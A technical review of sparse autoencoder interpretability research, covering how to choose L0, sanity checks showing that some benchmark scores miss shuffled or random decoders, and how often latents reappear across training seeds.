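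The drop in SCR and TPP could also reflect real mixing. The SAEs in which they fell had L0s of 50 and 100, which are too low for that layer according to *Sparse but Wrong*, so some latents may have become more mixed during training. But sparse probing and several other scores improved in the same SAEs, which is hard to explain if mixing was getting worse. The tests on artificial data are better evidence against SCR and TPP, because the right answer there does not depend on what training does.

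### Choosing the right L0

Setting L0 too high also makes the SAE mix features. At an L0 of 18 in the 50-feature test, the SAE learned some mixed latents but also many correct ones. When more latents than features are active, the SAE can probably reconstruct the activations in several ways, so training favors one latent per feature less strongly.

An L0 that is too low is harder to correct than one that is too high. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started one SAE at an L0 of 20 and another at 2, and gradually moved both to 11. The first learned the right features, but the second kept many wrong ones. It is therefore better to lower L0 during training than to raise it.

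For a real model, nobody knows the true L0, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose looking for signs of mixing in the dictionary. Their measure is the average similarity between all pairs of latent directions, ignoring sign:

c = average of |cosine similarity of latents i and j| over all pairs

Suppose two latents represent perpendicular features, but each also contains a component of 0.3 along the same third feature. Their similarity is then 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 instead of 0. The more latents share unwanted components, the higher c becomes.

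To use the measure, a researcher trains SAEs at many L0s and looks for the L0 with the lowest c. In the 50-feature test, c was lowest at the true L0 of 11. For SAEs with only 25 latents, c was lowest at an L0 of about 7.6, the average number of active features among the 25 most common. The right L0 therefore depends on width as well as on the data, so a sweep that changes width while holding L0 fixed may move some SAEs further from the right L0.

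The pattern is less clear in language models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs with about 33,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, with three seeds at each L0. In both models, c rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and sparse probing performed best near that point. The Llama curve had a clear minimum. At layer 5 of Gemma, c was almost flat over a wide range above 200 that included its minimum, so the researchers used the bend in the curve instead. They recommend the measure mainly for ruling out L0s that are clearly too low.

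At layer 12 of Gemma, they estimate that the right L0 is 200 to 250. Most of the public SAEs they checked, across several models, had L0s below 100. They suspect that mixed latents are part of the reason steering with SAEs has worked poorly, although Jørgensen and Hansen found that SAEs with low and high L0s steered about equally well.

### Is there one correct L0?

Most SAE papers treat L0 as a trade-off, accepting some reconstruction error so that there are fewer active latents to read. Karvonen and colleagues take a version of this view when they recommend an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise between scores that peak at different L0s. If *Sparse but Wrong* is right, an SAE at the low end of that range is easier to read only because each token has fewer active latents, and those latents are less meaningful.

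The evidence that a very low L0 damages a dictionary is strong. It includes a proof for a simple case, experiments with known features, and matching signs in two language models. The evidence for a single correct L0 is weaker. At an L0 of 750 on Gemma, some latents appeared to become cleaner and others more mixed, which suggests that the best L0 varies by latent. JumpReLU SAEs degraded less at high L0s, perhaps because each latent has its own threshold.

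SynthSAEBench also complicates the claim. About 34 of its features are active at once, or somewhat fewer counting only the 4,096 most common. For Matryoshka SAEs, F1 was highest at an L0 of 25 to 30, which roughly matches the number of active features. For the other four designs, F1 was highest at 15, the lowest L0 tested, while MCC was as good or better at higher L0s. So even when the true features are known, the best L0 for a given design can depend on whether one cares more about the latents' directions (MCC) or about when they are active (F1).

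### Good L0, wrong features

Setting L0 correctly does not guarantee that an SAE finds the right features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, three SAE designs had the true L0 of 20 and as many latents as true features (3,200). They recovered only 7% to 9% of the features but explained about 71% of the variance. The features were independent, so correlations between them cannot explain the low recovery. The SAEs mainly found the most common features, which affect reconstruction error the most.

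*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* then tests whether the usual scores would reveal a failure like this in a language model. The researchers trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, restricting one part of each SAE. In the frozen-decoder version, every latent keeps its random starting direction. In the frozen-encoder version, the encoder's weights stay random, so training can adjust each latent's threshold but not what it responds to. In the soft-frozen version, each direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

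The main results seem to count against the scores, because the restricted SAEs scored about as well as ordinary ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 on autointerp, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on RAVEL. But the results vary a lot between the three restricted versions. With a BatchTopK SAE, freezing the decoder gave 0.57 to 0.62 on RAVEL, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for ordinary training. With JumpReLU, freezing the decoder or the encoder lowered explained variance from 0.85 to about 0.6, while soft freezing lowered it only to 0.79.

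The soft-frozen SAE is also much less random than its name suggests. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any one perpendicular direction learned in training. A similarity of 0.6 leaves plenty of room for learning, since two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The soft-frozen SAE's good scores therefore do not show that random directions are as good as learned ones.

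The frozen-decoder SAE is a more informative control. Its decoder directions were random, yet it matched the ordinary BatchTopK SAE's sparse probing score of 0.70 at an L0 of 225. Its encoder could still learn when each latent should be active, and sparse probing uses only the latent activations.

### Shuffling the decoder

Chanin isolated this blind spot with a simpler control. He took a finished Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents and shuffled its decoder, so that each latent was active on the same tokens as before but had another latent's direction. He also made an SAE with random weights and the same L0. These scores come from a reduced version of SAEBench, so they can be compared only with each other:

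| Score | Original | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, k = 5 | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Autointerp | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, 10 latents zeroed | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 latents zeroed | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

The two sparse-probing scores and autointerp don't use the decoder, so they cannot distinguish the shuffled SAE from the original. The shuffled SAE would be useless for steering, because turning up the "baseball" latent would add the direction of an unrelated latent. RAVEL and SCR both collapse, as they should. Chanin says TPP does too, but the original SAE's TPP score varied by 0.029 between rescorings, and there were only three, so a fall of 0.042 could be noise.

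In ordinary training, the encoder and decoder develop together, which is probably why sparse probing could track MCC, a measure of decoder directions. Relying on sparse probing becomes risky when a new design changes how the encoder and decoder are linked. Reporting explained variance alongside it would catch a shuffled decoder.

The last column also provides a baseline. Random weights score about 0.74 on both sparse-probing tests, where guessing between two balanced classes would score 0.5. An SAE that scores 0.80 is 0.30 above chance, but only about 0.06 of that comes from training.

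### SAEs for models that have learned nothing

A control can also change the language model while keeping the SAE's training the same. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. They measured how well a language model could use a latent's description to recognise the tokens that activated the latent.

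In the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped. The gap was wider in the smallest models, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that autointerp could separate a trained one-layer model from a random one. Reconstruction was also often similar. Loss recovered is not a fair way to compare the two versions, because a random model predicts text so badly that replacing its activations barely changes its loss.

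Autointerp scores did fall almost to chance in one control, where Heap and colleagues gave every token a fresh random input each time it appeared, so that even two uses of "cat" had nothing in common. With ordinary inputs, a random model receives the same list of numbers for "cat" every time. Its layers scramble that list without erasing it, so an SAE can learn a readable "cat" latent even though the model's weights encode nothing about cats.

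Such a latent correctly describes the random model's activations. To distinguish such latents from ones that reflect learning, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, the spread grew in later layers, as expected if latents came to represent more abstract properties. In the random models, latents mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens. This spread is only a rough sign of abstraction, because the control with fresh random inputs also had a high spread.

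### How far artificial results carry over

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call SynthSAEBench a lower-bound test. Its features are linear directions, which SAEs were designed to handle, so a design that fails there is unlikely to work on a language model. This reasoning holds only if the artificial task is easier in every way that matters. In the *Sanity Checks* data, 3,200 random directions share 100 dimensions, so a feature's closest neighbour has an average similarity of roughly 0.37, compared with 0.15 in SynthSAEBench. If features in real models overlap less than those in the artificial data, some designs could fail the artificial test and still work in practice.

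SynthSAEBench reproduces several patterns from language models. For example, Matryoshka SAEs learn good latents despite poor reconstruction, and supervised probes outperform SAEs. This counts in the benchmark's favour, but researchers already knew these patterns when they built it, so the matches are weaker evidence than successful predictions would be. Matryoshka also stayed ahead on latent quality under most changes to the data, such as deeper trees or stronger correlations. But plain ReLU SAEs had the highest MCC when the sizes of active features varied much more, and nobody knows which version of the data is closest to a real model.

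Artificial data are most convincing when a researcher isolates a cause by changing one property and holding the others fixed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 1,536 down to 256. Features overlap more when there are fewer dimensions, and most designs then explained less of the variance. Matching Pursuit explained more, even as its MCC and F1 fell, so it must have been using accidental overlaps to improve its reconstruction. A researcher could not run this experiment on a language model, because nobody can set the overlap or check the features there.

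Artificial data are better for showing that a score is bad than for showing that it is good. A score that ranks a perfect dictionary below ordinary SAEs is faulty, whatever real features are like. Sparse probing's success depends more on what the features are like. In two of Chanin's altered data sets, where features were active more often or varied more in size, it also tracked quality on the rare features that the SAEs supposedly had no latents for, with correlations of about 0.7. A probe can evidently detect some features through other latents that tend to be active with them. A language model's SAE could therefore score high for "nurse" without having a latent that represents nurses.

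## Do runs that differ only in their seed find the same features?

Two SAEs trained on the same activations from different seeds usually share some features, but a large part of each dictionary may have no close counterpart in the other. Published estimates of the shared part range from under 2% to more than 90%. They vary partly because width, L0, architecture and training length all affect the overlap, and partly because researchers use different rules to decide whether two latents are the same.

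### How to match two dictionaries

An SAE's latents have no natural order. Swapping latents 5 and 9, along with their encoder rows, biases and directions, leaves the reconstructions unchanged. Latent 5 in one run is therefore normally unrelated to latent 5 in a run with a different seed, and researchers have to find each latent's counterpart before comparing latents across runs.

Researchers usually match latents between two SAEs by cosine similarity. Nearest matching pairs each latent in the first SAE with the most similar latent in the second, even if another latent has the same partner. One-to-one matching gives every latent its own partner and maximizes the total similarity. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best one-to-one matching without trying every possible pairing, of which there are more than two quintillion for just twenty latents.

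In this invented example, the two methods disagree:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| A2 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

Nearest matching pairs both A1 and A2 with B1, and A3 with B3. If a match needs a similarity of at least 0.7, two of the three latents (67%) have a counterpart. One-to-one matching pairs A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3, for a total similarity of 1.85. Giving B1 to A2 instead would lower the total to 1.70. With one-to-one matching, only one of the three latents (33%) has a counterpart at the same threshold. The count could drop in this way if the first SAE has split a feature that the second keeps in a single latent.

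Nearest matching can also give a different share depending on which set of latents it starts from. From the B latents, the best similarities are 0.95, 0.40 and 0.50, so the share is 33%.

The choice of matching method seems to matter little in real dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose found that the Hungarian algorithm, which matches latents one to one, paired most latents with their nearest neighbours, and that switching methods left the shared percentage almost unchanged. Nearest-neighbour matching also takes much less time and memory. Their research group, EleutherAI, reported in a blog post that one-to-one matching of SAEs with 131,000 latents took eight hours and more than 300 GB of memory.

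### Two runs, then nine

Paulo and Belrose trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of a feedforward layer in Pythia-160M. The runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their initial weights. Paulo and Belrose matched the latents of each pair of SAEs twice, once by encoder rows and once by decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7.

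By this rule, two runs shared 42% of their latents. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. The Llama SAEs were wider and were trained on a different language model, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference lowered the overlap.

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia, for nine in total. About 35% of the latents in a typical run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had a 42% chance of having a counterpart in each new run, independently of the other runs, only 0.58⁸ ≈ 1% would be unmatched in all eight. Some latents must therefore reappear in nearly every run and others in almost none. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, later estimated how often individual latents reappear.

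The 42% is only approximate. EleutherAI's post gives 53% for two SAEs of the same width on the same layer, with the same amount of training data and the same rule. In that post, adding a third SAE cut the unmatched share from 47% to 35%, which the published study reached only with nine SAEs. If such similar comparisons can differ by 11 percentage points, a gap of a few points between two designs is weak evidence of a real difference.

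Many unshared latents are still readable. Paulo and Belrose scored the latents with a version of autointerp on which guessing scores 0.5. One latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and scored 0.865. Its partner in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10 and a vague description about characters inside longer words. They chose this example for its contrast, and latents found in more runs scored higher on average. But a good description evidently doesn't guarantee that a second run would find the same latent, and any single run probably misses some readable ones.

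### Which settings change the overlap

Paulo and Belrose also varied the training settings and found that:

- wider SAEs overlap less;
- TopK SAEs with a higher k overlap less;
- longer training increases the overlap;
- ReLU and Gated SAEs trained with an L1 penalty overlap more than TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity.

Overlap was roughly constant across the middle layers of Pythia and lower in the earliest layers and the last layer. In GPT-2 and another small model, SmolLM, SAEs on feedforward outputs agreed more than SAEs on the residual stream, but not in Pythia.

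The effects of k and training length have since reappeared in a separate sweep. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on Pythia-70M, with three seeds at each of three values of k. They called a latent stable if its nearest match in each of the other two runs had a decoder similarity of at least 0.7. After a billion tokens, 64% of latents were stable at k = 64, 56% at k = 128 and 3.4% at k = 256.

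Most of the latents at k = 256 were never active, which explains part of the collapse. Among latents active often enough to assess, the stable share rose to about 16%, still far below the shares at the two lower values of k. Lim and colleagues also checked whether the 0.7 threshold was too strict for these SAEs by setting a new one for each k, based on similarities between randomly chosen latents. Even then, at most 15% of latents at k = 256 had a match, compared with 66% to 84% at the lower values.

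The direction of the effect therefore seems reliable, but its size at k = 256 may not apply to ordinary SAEs, which are sparser. The SAEs tested here used 256 latents on each token, half the number of dimensions in Pythia-70M's activations (512).

### Studies that found high agreement

Before Paulo and Belrose, researchers had reported that SAEs were fairly stable. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, compared ReLU SAEs trained on GPT-2 small with two different seeds. They matched each feature to its nearest counterpart and judged the features similar. SAEs trained only to preserve the model's output, rather than to reconstruct its activations, did not learn similar features across seeds. Apparently, several different dictionaries can produce the same output. Adding a loss term that made the SAEs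 reproduce the activations of later layers restored the agreement.

Paulo and Belrose cite this study and another as finding that more than 90% of latents were shared in GPT-2, and suggest that those SAEs agreed more because they were smaller and used ReLU instead of TopK. Size is a doubtful explanation for Braun and colleagues' result, because their dictionaries began with 46,080 latents and about 26,000 stayed in use, not many fewer than the 32,768 in the SAEs on Pythia. Architecture is more plausible, since SAEs trained with an L1 penalty also agreed more in Paulo and Belrose's comparison on GPT-2.

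Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) found the opposite ranking in *Position*. They argue that researchers should routinely measure consistency between runs, and propose the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC) as a score. PW-MCC averages the decoder similarity of all matched pairs. It is the same as the MCC used on artificial data, except that a second trained dictionary replaces the true features. In the three-latent example, the score is (0.95 + 0.40 + 0.50) / 3 ≈ 0.62.

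Song and colleagues trained seven designs on 500 million tokens, with 16,384 latents for Pythia-160M and 65,536 for Gemma 2 2B. They tried six sparsity settings for each design and reported the one with the highest PW-MCC:

| Design | Pythia-160M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Gated | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Matryoshka | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| P-anneal | 0.61 | 0.57 |
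| JumpReLU | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 0.47 | 0.57 |

TopK ranks first on both models, and ReLU ranks last or ties for last. JumpReLU ranks near the bottom on Pythia but ties for second on Gemma, so a ranking from one model may not hold on another.

Paulo and Belrose may have reached a conflicting result partly because they compared designs at similar sparsity, while Song and colleagues compared each design at its best setting. The best TopK SAE on Pythia had a k of 20, the lowest value tested, which fits Paulo and Belrose's finding that overlap falls as k rises. The best ReLU SAE on Pythia had the strongest penalty tested, so a stronger penalty might have raised the score further.

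Dead latents, which are almost never active, could also lower a dictionary's similarity score, because little in training pushes them towards the same direction in every run. If the live latents in a dictionary have an average similarity of 0.80 and the dead ones 0.10, a dictionary with 30% dead latents scores 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.59. Song and colleagues' ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs on Pythia had more dead latents than their TopK and Gated ones. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) reports that Paulo and Belrose, in a public discussion of their own paper, also suggested dead latents as a partial explanation. Comparing only live latents at equal L0 would help to settle which design is more consistent.

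Song and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect consistency from TopK. They prove that two dictionaries must be identical, apart from the order and scale of their latents, if both reconstruct the data perfectly, neither gives the same result for two different combinations of k latents, and the data cover enough combinations. Real SAEs do not reconstruct perfectly, so the theorem describes an ideal case. On artificial data close to that case, with as many latents as true features and the correct k, TopK's latents matched the true features with a score of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for ReLU.

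In their other artificial tests, SAEs with 160 latents for 80 true features scored 0.95 for matching the true features but only 0.77 for matching each other. Several latents could represent the same feature, and different runs ended up with different sets of latents. Low agreement between runs therefore doesn't always mean that the features are wrong. Runs can also agree on wrong features, because a k that is too low can make every run mix correlated features in the same way. This may have happened with the winning TopK SAE on Pythia, which had a k of 20.

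### How the counting rule changes the percentage

PW-MCC is the average similarity across matched pairs of latents, so a score of 0.80 doesn't mean that 80% of latents are shared. If every pair has a similarity of 0.69, the PW-MCC is 0.69, but the two dictionaries share no latents at a threshold of 0.7. If 42% of pairs are identical and the rest have a similarity of 0.3, the PW-MCC is 0.42 + 0.58 × 0.3 ≈ 0.59, although only 42% of latents are shared.

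The counting rule does not explain the whole gap between Song and colleagues' result and the 42%. They report that about 83% of the TopK pairs on Pythia had similarities above 0.58. Given their other published ranges, an average of 0.82 is possible only if more than half of all pairs exceed 0.7. Song and colleagues' SAEs were half as wide as Paulo and Belrose's and came from a different layer and part of the model, so some of the remaining gap is probably real. But to be counted in the 42%, features also needed matching encoder rows.

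The share of features that two runs have in common can depend heavily on the matching rule. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) applied several rules to the same SAEs, trained on images of handwritten digits. For 48% of latents, the nearest decoder match was above 0.7. Only 1.7% of latents were shared under Paulo and Belrose's rule, which requires one-to-one matching and agreement between encoder and decoder.

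The percentage also depends on which latents are in the denominator. On Pythia-70M, Jedryszek and Crook found that a penalty on large weights raised the proportion of live latents that were strictly shared from under 2% to about 35%. But for the SAEs with a k of 40, the penalty also cut the number of live latents from 16,384 to 1,699. The number of shared latents therefore grew much less than the percentage did, from fewer than 330 to about 600.

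Paulo and Belrose chose a similarity threshold of 0.7 because it excluded more than 99% of the latents whose encoder and decoder matchings disagreed. Their appendix reports an average similarity of 0.72 where the two matchings agreed and 0.33 where they disagreed. Because 0.72 is so close to the threshold, a slightly higher or lower cut-off could noticeably change the headline result. EleutherAI's post also reports a test that dropped the threshold and required only that the two matchings agree. More than 30% of latents were still unshared in SAEs with 131,000 latents.

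A similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, so latents matched at this level can still differ in real ways, but there is good evidence that they usually respond to the same text. Lim and colleagues found that the activity of stable latents and their matches had a median correlation of 0.90 at k = 64 and k = 128. Song and colleagues had a language model compare descriptions of matched latents on a scale from 1 to 10. Pairs with similarities above 0.58 averaged 8.3, while the least similar pairs averaged 1.7.

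Responding to the same input does not guarantee the same effect on the model. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on vision models by removing a latent's contribution, then separately removing its match's contribution and comparing the changes in the model's output. The test is

error = ‖second change − first change‖² / ‖first change‖²

and a pair passes if the error is at most 0.25. A second change in the same direction but half as large would just pass. Between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and width. These percentages include pairs that were never similar, so they do not show how often a pair above 0.7 would fail. But when Li fitted a rule to predict which pairs pass, it required a decoder similarity of at least 0.96 and an encoder similarity of at least 0.71. For someone who wants to replace one latent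 with another, a decoder similarity of 0.7 may be far too lenient.

Cosine similarity can also be misleading when activations are far from zero. Directions that point towards the average activation then look alike even if they represent different things. Brzozowski and Chung grouped Pythia-160M activations into clusters and found an average similarity of 0.362 between the cluster centres, which fell to 0.002 after they subtracted the overall average. The problem is most serious for SAEs that start from such centres or have to stay close to them.

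### What the runs still have in common

Agreement at the end of training is informative only if the runs started from different initializations. Brzozowski and Chung point out that the runs all began with the same decoder directions in the comparisons that made archetypal SAEs seem unusually stable. These SAEs build their directions from a fixed set of cluster centres. The Gemma Scope SAEs similarly shared a seed.

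One experiment separated the archetypal design from its shared starting point by giving ordinary TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M the same start. The distance between TopK runs, defined as one minus the average matched similarity, fell from 0.200 to 0.112, compared with 0.170 for archetypal SAEs. The shared start was therefore enough to produce the stability without the archetypal design. In a separate experiment with random starts, runs of both designs grew closer together during training, but after 50 million tokens the archetypal runs were still about twice as far apart as the TopK runs.

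Paulo and Belrose's runs started from different initial weights but saw the same data in the same order. Lim and colleagues also kept the data and its order fixed. So did Song and colleagues, according to Brzozowski and Chung's reading of the code. This isolates the effect of the initial weights, but leaves open whether the same latents would reappear if the data came in a different order or if the second SAE trained on a fresh sample of text. Lim and colleagues expect that a shared order makes latents easier to match.

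In Braun and colleagues' experiments, the seed changed both the initial weights and the text samples, and the ReLU SAEs still looked similar. So training on different data doesn't necessarily eliminate the agreement, at least for that design. For TopK SAEs, the 42% may overestimate the overlap between the features two independent teams would find, because the teams would normally use different data as well as different initial weights.

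## Why do some features fail to reappear, and does it matter?

The best current explanation is that several features can lie in a low-dimensional region, and runs with different seeds divide that region differently among their latents. The latents that fail to reappear add little to an SAE's average reconstruction or to the model's predictions. They matter more for claims about a particular latent, because a second run may not contain it.

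### Ninety-six runs of one recipe

To measure how often each latent comes back, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2. Each had 16,384 latents and a k of 64. All of them trained on the same billion tokens in the same order, so the runs differed only in their initial weights. The researchers took one SAE as an anchor and searched for each of its latents in the other 95:

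reappearance rate = (number of other runs with a match) / 95

A match is any latent whose decoder direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. This rule ignores the encoder and lets two latents share a match, so it is easier to satisfy than Paulo and Belrose's. Switching to one-to-one matching hardly changed which latents had a match.

A latent counts as stable if its rate is at least 95% (91 or more matches) and as unstable if its rate is at most 5% (four or fewer).

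One comparison could not separate these groups. It would show about 75% of latents shared whether three quarters of them appear in every run and the rest never come back, or every latent has a 75% chance of coming back each time. After 95 comparisons, each latent in the first case has either 95 matches or none. In the second case, most latents have between 63 and 80 matches, and the chance that a given one reaches 91 is less than one in ten million. The method is less exact near its cut-offs, since a latent with a true match rate of 90% would reach 91 matches about 3% of the time.

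The average rate in the real SAEs was about 75%, and the latents were closer to the first case. Gerasimov and colleagues classed 52.2% of them as stable and 9.8% as unstable, which leaves 38% in between. Another of their tables lists 44.7% and 8.0% for the same model, layer and width, so the split is approximate.

The unstable share also depends heavily on the setting. Across 27 combinations of model, layer and width, it ranged from 0.5% at layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B to 46.8% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M with 65,000 latents. At layers 4 and 7 of GPT-2, wider SAEs had a smaller unstable share, which seems to conflict with Paulo and Belrose's finding that wider SAEs overlap less. One possible reason is that any similar latent counts as a match under the looser rule, and a wider dictionary has more candidates.

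### What the unstable latents contribute

Unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. The automatic descriptions of unstable latents often mentioned spelling patterns, such as words that start with "Tro" or contain "cran". Descriptions of stable latents more often named phrases or grammatical roles, such as "so as to" or reflexive pronouns. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11.3% of those of stable ones. Given only the descriptions, GPT-5 correctly classified 88 of 100 latents as stable or unstable.

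Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much the latents matter by setting randomly chosen ones to zero. They removed four unstable latents for every stable one, because unstable latents are active less often and tend to have lower values. This ratio more than makes up for the difference in frequency (4 × 0.18% = 0.72%). Even so, removing the unstable latents barely lowered explained variance, while removing a quarter as many stable ones lowered it substantially. Next-token loss followed the same pattern when the researchers put the altered reconstructions back into GPT-2.

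The experiment is good evidence that unstable latents contribute little on average, but an average can obscure large effects on rare tokens. If a latent is active on one token in a million and removing it raises the loss on that token by 5, the average loss rises by only 0.000005. Such a latent would look useless in this test, yet it could be what someone studying that rare case needs.

### How several features can share a plane

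Gerasimov and colleagues propose that many unstable latents come from small regions of activation space that several features share. Each run covers the same region but can use a different basis for it, meaning a different set of directions. In this invented example, two runs each have three latents in the same plane:

| | First latent | Second latent | Third latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | (1, 0) | (−0.5, 0.87) | (−0.5, −0.87) |
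| Run B | (0.5, 0.87) | (−1, 0) | (0.5, −0.87) |

The directions in each run are 120 degrees apart, and run B's are run A's turned by 60 degrees. The activation (1.5, 0.87) has an exact reconstruction in both:

- Run A: 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (−0.5, 0.87)
- Run B: 2 × (0.5, 0.87) + 1 × (0.5, −0.87)

Both runs use two active latents, with values of 2 and 1, so their squared error, L0 and L1 norm are the same. Any other activation in the plane also lies between two neighbouring directions of each run, so two latents are enough to represent it. Yet each latent's closest match in the other run has a similarity of only 0.5, so by the 0.7 rule none of run A's latents reappears in run B.

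The data would favor one dictionary over the others if the plane held just three features that were active one at a time. A dictionary aligned with those features would need only one latent per activation, which would help an SAE that limits the number of active latents. The ambiguity is more likely when the plane holds more features than the SAE has latents for, or when several features are often active together.

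A test on artificial data shows that SAEs can learn unstable latents when features share a region. Gerasimov and colleagues made 100 features in 32 dimensions, 80 pointing in any direction and 20 confined to one plane. They summed eight features to make each activation and trained SAEs with several seeds. The unrestricted features reappeared almost every time, while those in the plane reappeared about 25% of the time. Across runs, the latents learned for the plane also covered more similar regions than expected by chance.

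This result doesn't fully match the drawing. Twenty directions spread around a plane are 18 degrees apart on average, and a similarity threshold of 0.7 allows matches up to about 46 degrees apart. If each run had produced 20 latents in the plane, nearly all of them would have had a match. The low match rate suggests that the runs produced fewer latents there, or that many of the learned directions pointed partly out of the plane.

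For the real SAEs, the evidence is about the unstable latents as a group, starting with their effective rank. This estimates how many dimensions a set of directions uses, giving less weight to dimensions it barely uses. Unstable latents had an effective rank of 59% to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for equally large sets of stable latents. That is still 450 to 500 dimensions, so the plane can only illustrate what happens within small groups of latents.

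Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the main directions of the unstable latents in one run accounted for the unstable latents in another almost as well as for those in the original run. A classifier trained to identify unstable latents by their directions also transferred between runs, with an F1 of roughly 0.7 in both cases. Labelling every latent unstable would have scored about 0.2.

The unstable latents from different runs therefore lie in much the same part of the space. This could be because they respond to similar word fragments, even if they aren't different bases for the same few features. A more direct test would check whether a small group of unstable latents from one run spans the same few dimensions as a small group from another. Gerasimov and colleagues say that their results do not prove that shared regions cause every case of instability.

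### Design and training length

The type of SAE makes a large difference. These are some of the results for GPT-2, all with 16,384 latents:

| Design | L0 | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
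| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

ReLU has almost no unstable latents but reconstructs much less well than TopK at a similar L0. Raising k improves TopK's reconstruction and makes its latents less stable. HierarchicalTopK, which trains one dictionary to work at several values of k, has more stable latents than TopK but reconstructs somewhat less well. JumpReLU lies between ReLU and TopK. With an L0 of 93, it matches the explained variance of TopK with an L0 of 80 and has about a third as many unstable latents, but it activates 13 more latents per token.

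These results agree with Paulo and Belrose's ranking of ReLU above TopK for consistency, and disagree with Song and colleagues' ranking. They come from one layer of one model, so they do not settle the dispute.

As Gerasimov and colleagues increased training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%. The share of stable features kept growing, but more and more slowly.

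Reconstruction improves much earlier than agreement between dictionaries does. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, the share of latents that strictly matched the reference rose from 2% to 17% to 29%. For ReLU SAEs, it rose from 28% to 41% to 47%. Loss recovered was already close to the reference's after 5 million tokens.

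These percentages probably come from runs that started from the same initial weights, in which case they don't measure agreement between seeds. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print as examples, the latents occupy the same position in both dictionaries (2,782 for one pair and 1,507 for the other). That would be very unlikely if the initial weights had differed. Runs with independent starts would probably match less often.

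Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, under four conditions, an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of the data and one trained on all of it approach the same dictionary as the data grows. Both runs must have the same objective, the average loss on each sample must approach the true average, training must get close to the minimum, and every minimum must have the same dictionary apart from the order of the latents. More data helps with the second condition, but not with the fourth. In the plane example, if activations are spread evenly in all directions, runs A and B are equally good minima however much data there is. This kind of ambiguity would produce a plateau like the one at 8%, though imperfect training could too.

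### Stability when the language model has random weights

Checking whether features reappear can reveal a problem that autointerp scores don't show. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their training procedure on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable latents fell sharply and most latents were unstable, across a wide range of similarity thresholds. Many latents from the random model still had high autointerp scores, as earlier tests by Heap and colleagues would suggest.

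Comparing runs with different seeds can expose latents that do not reflect learning, even when their descriptions look convincing. A latent's reappearance is weaker evidence that it does reflect learning, because different runs can also produce the same wrong features.

### Remedies and what they cost

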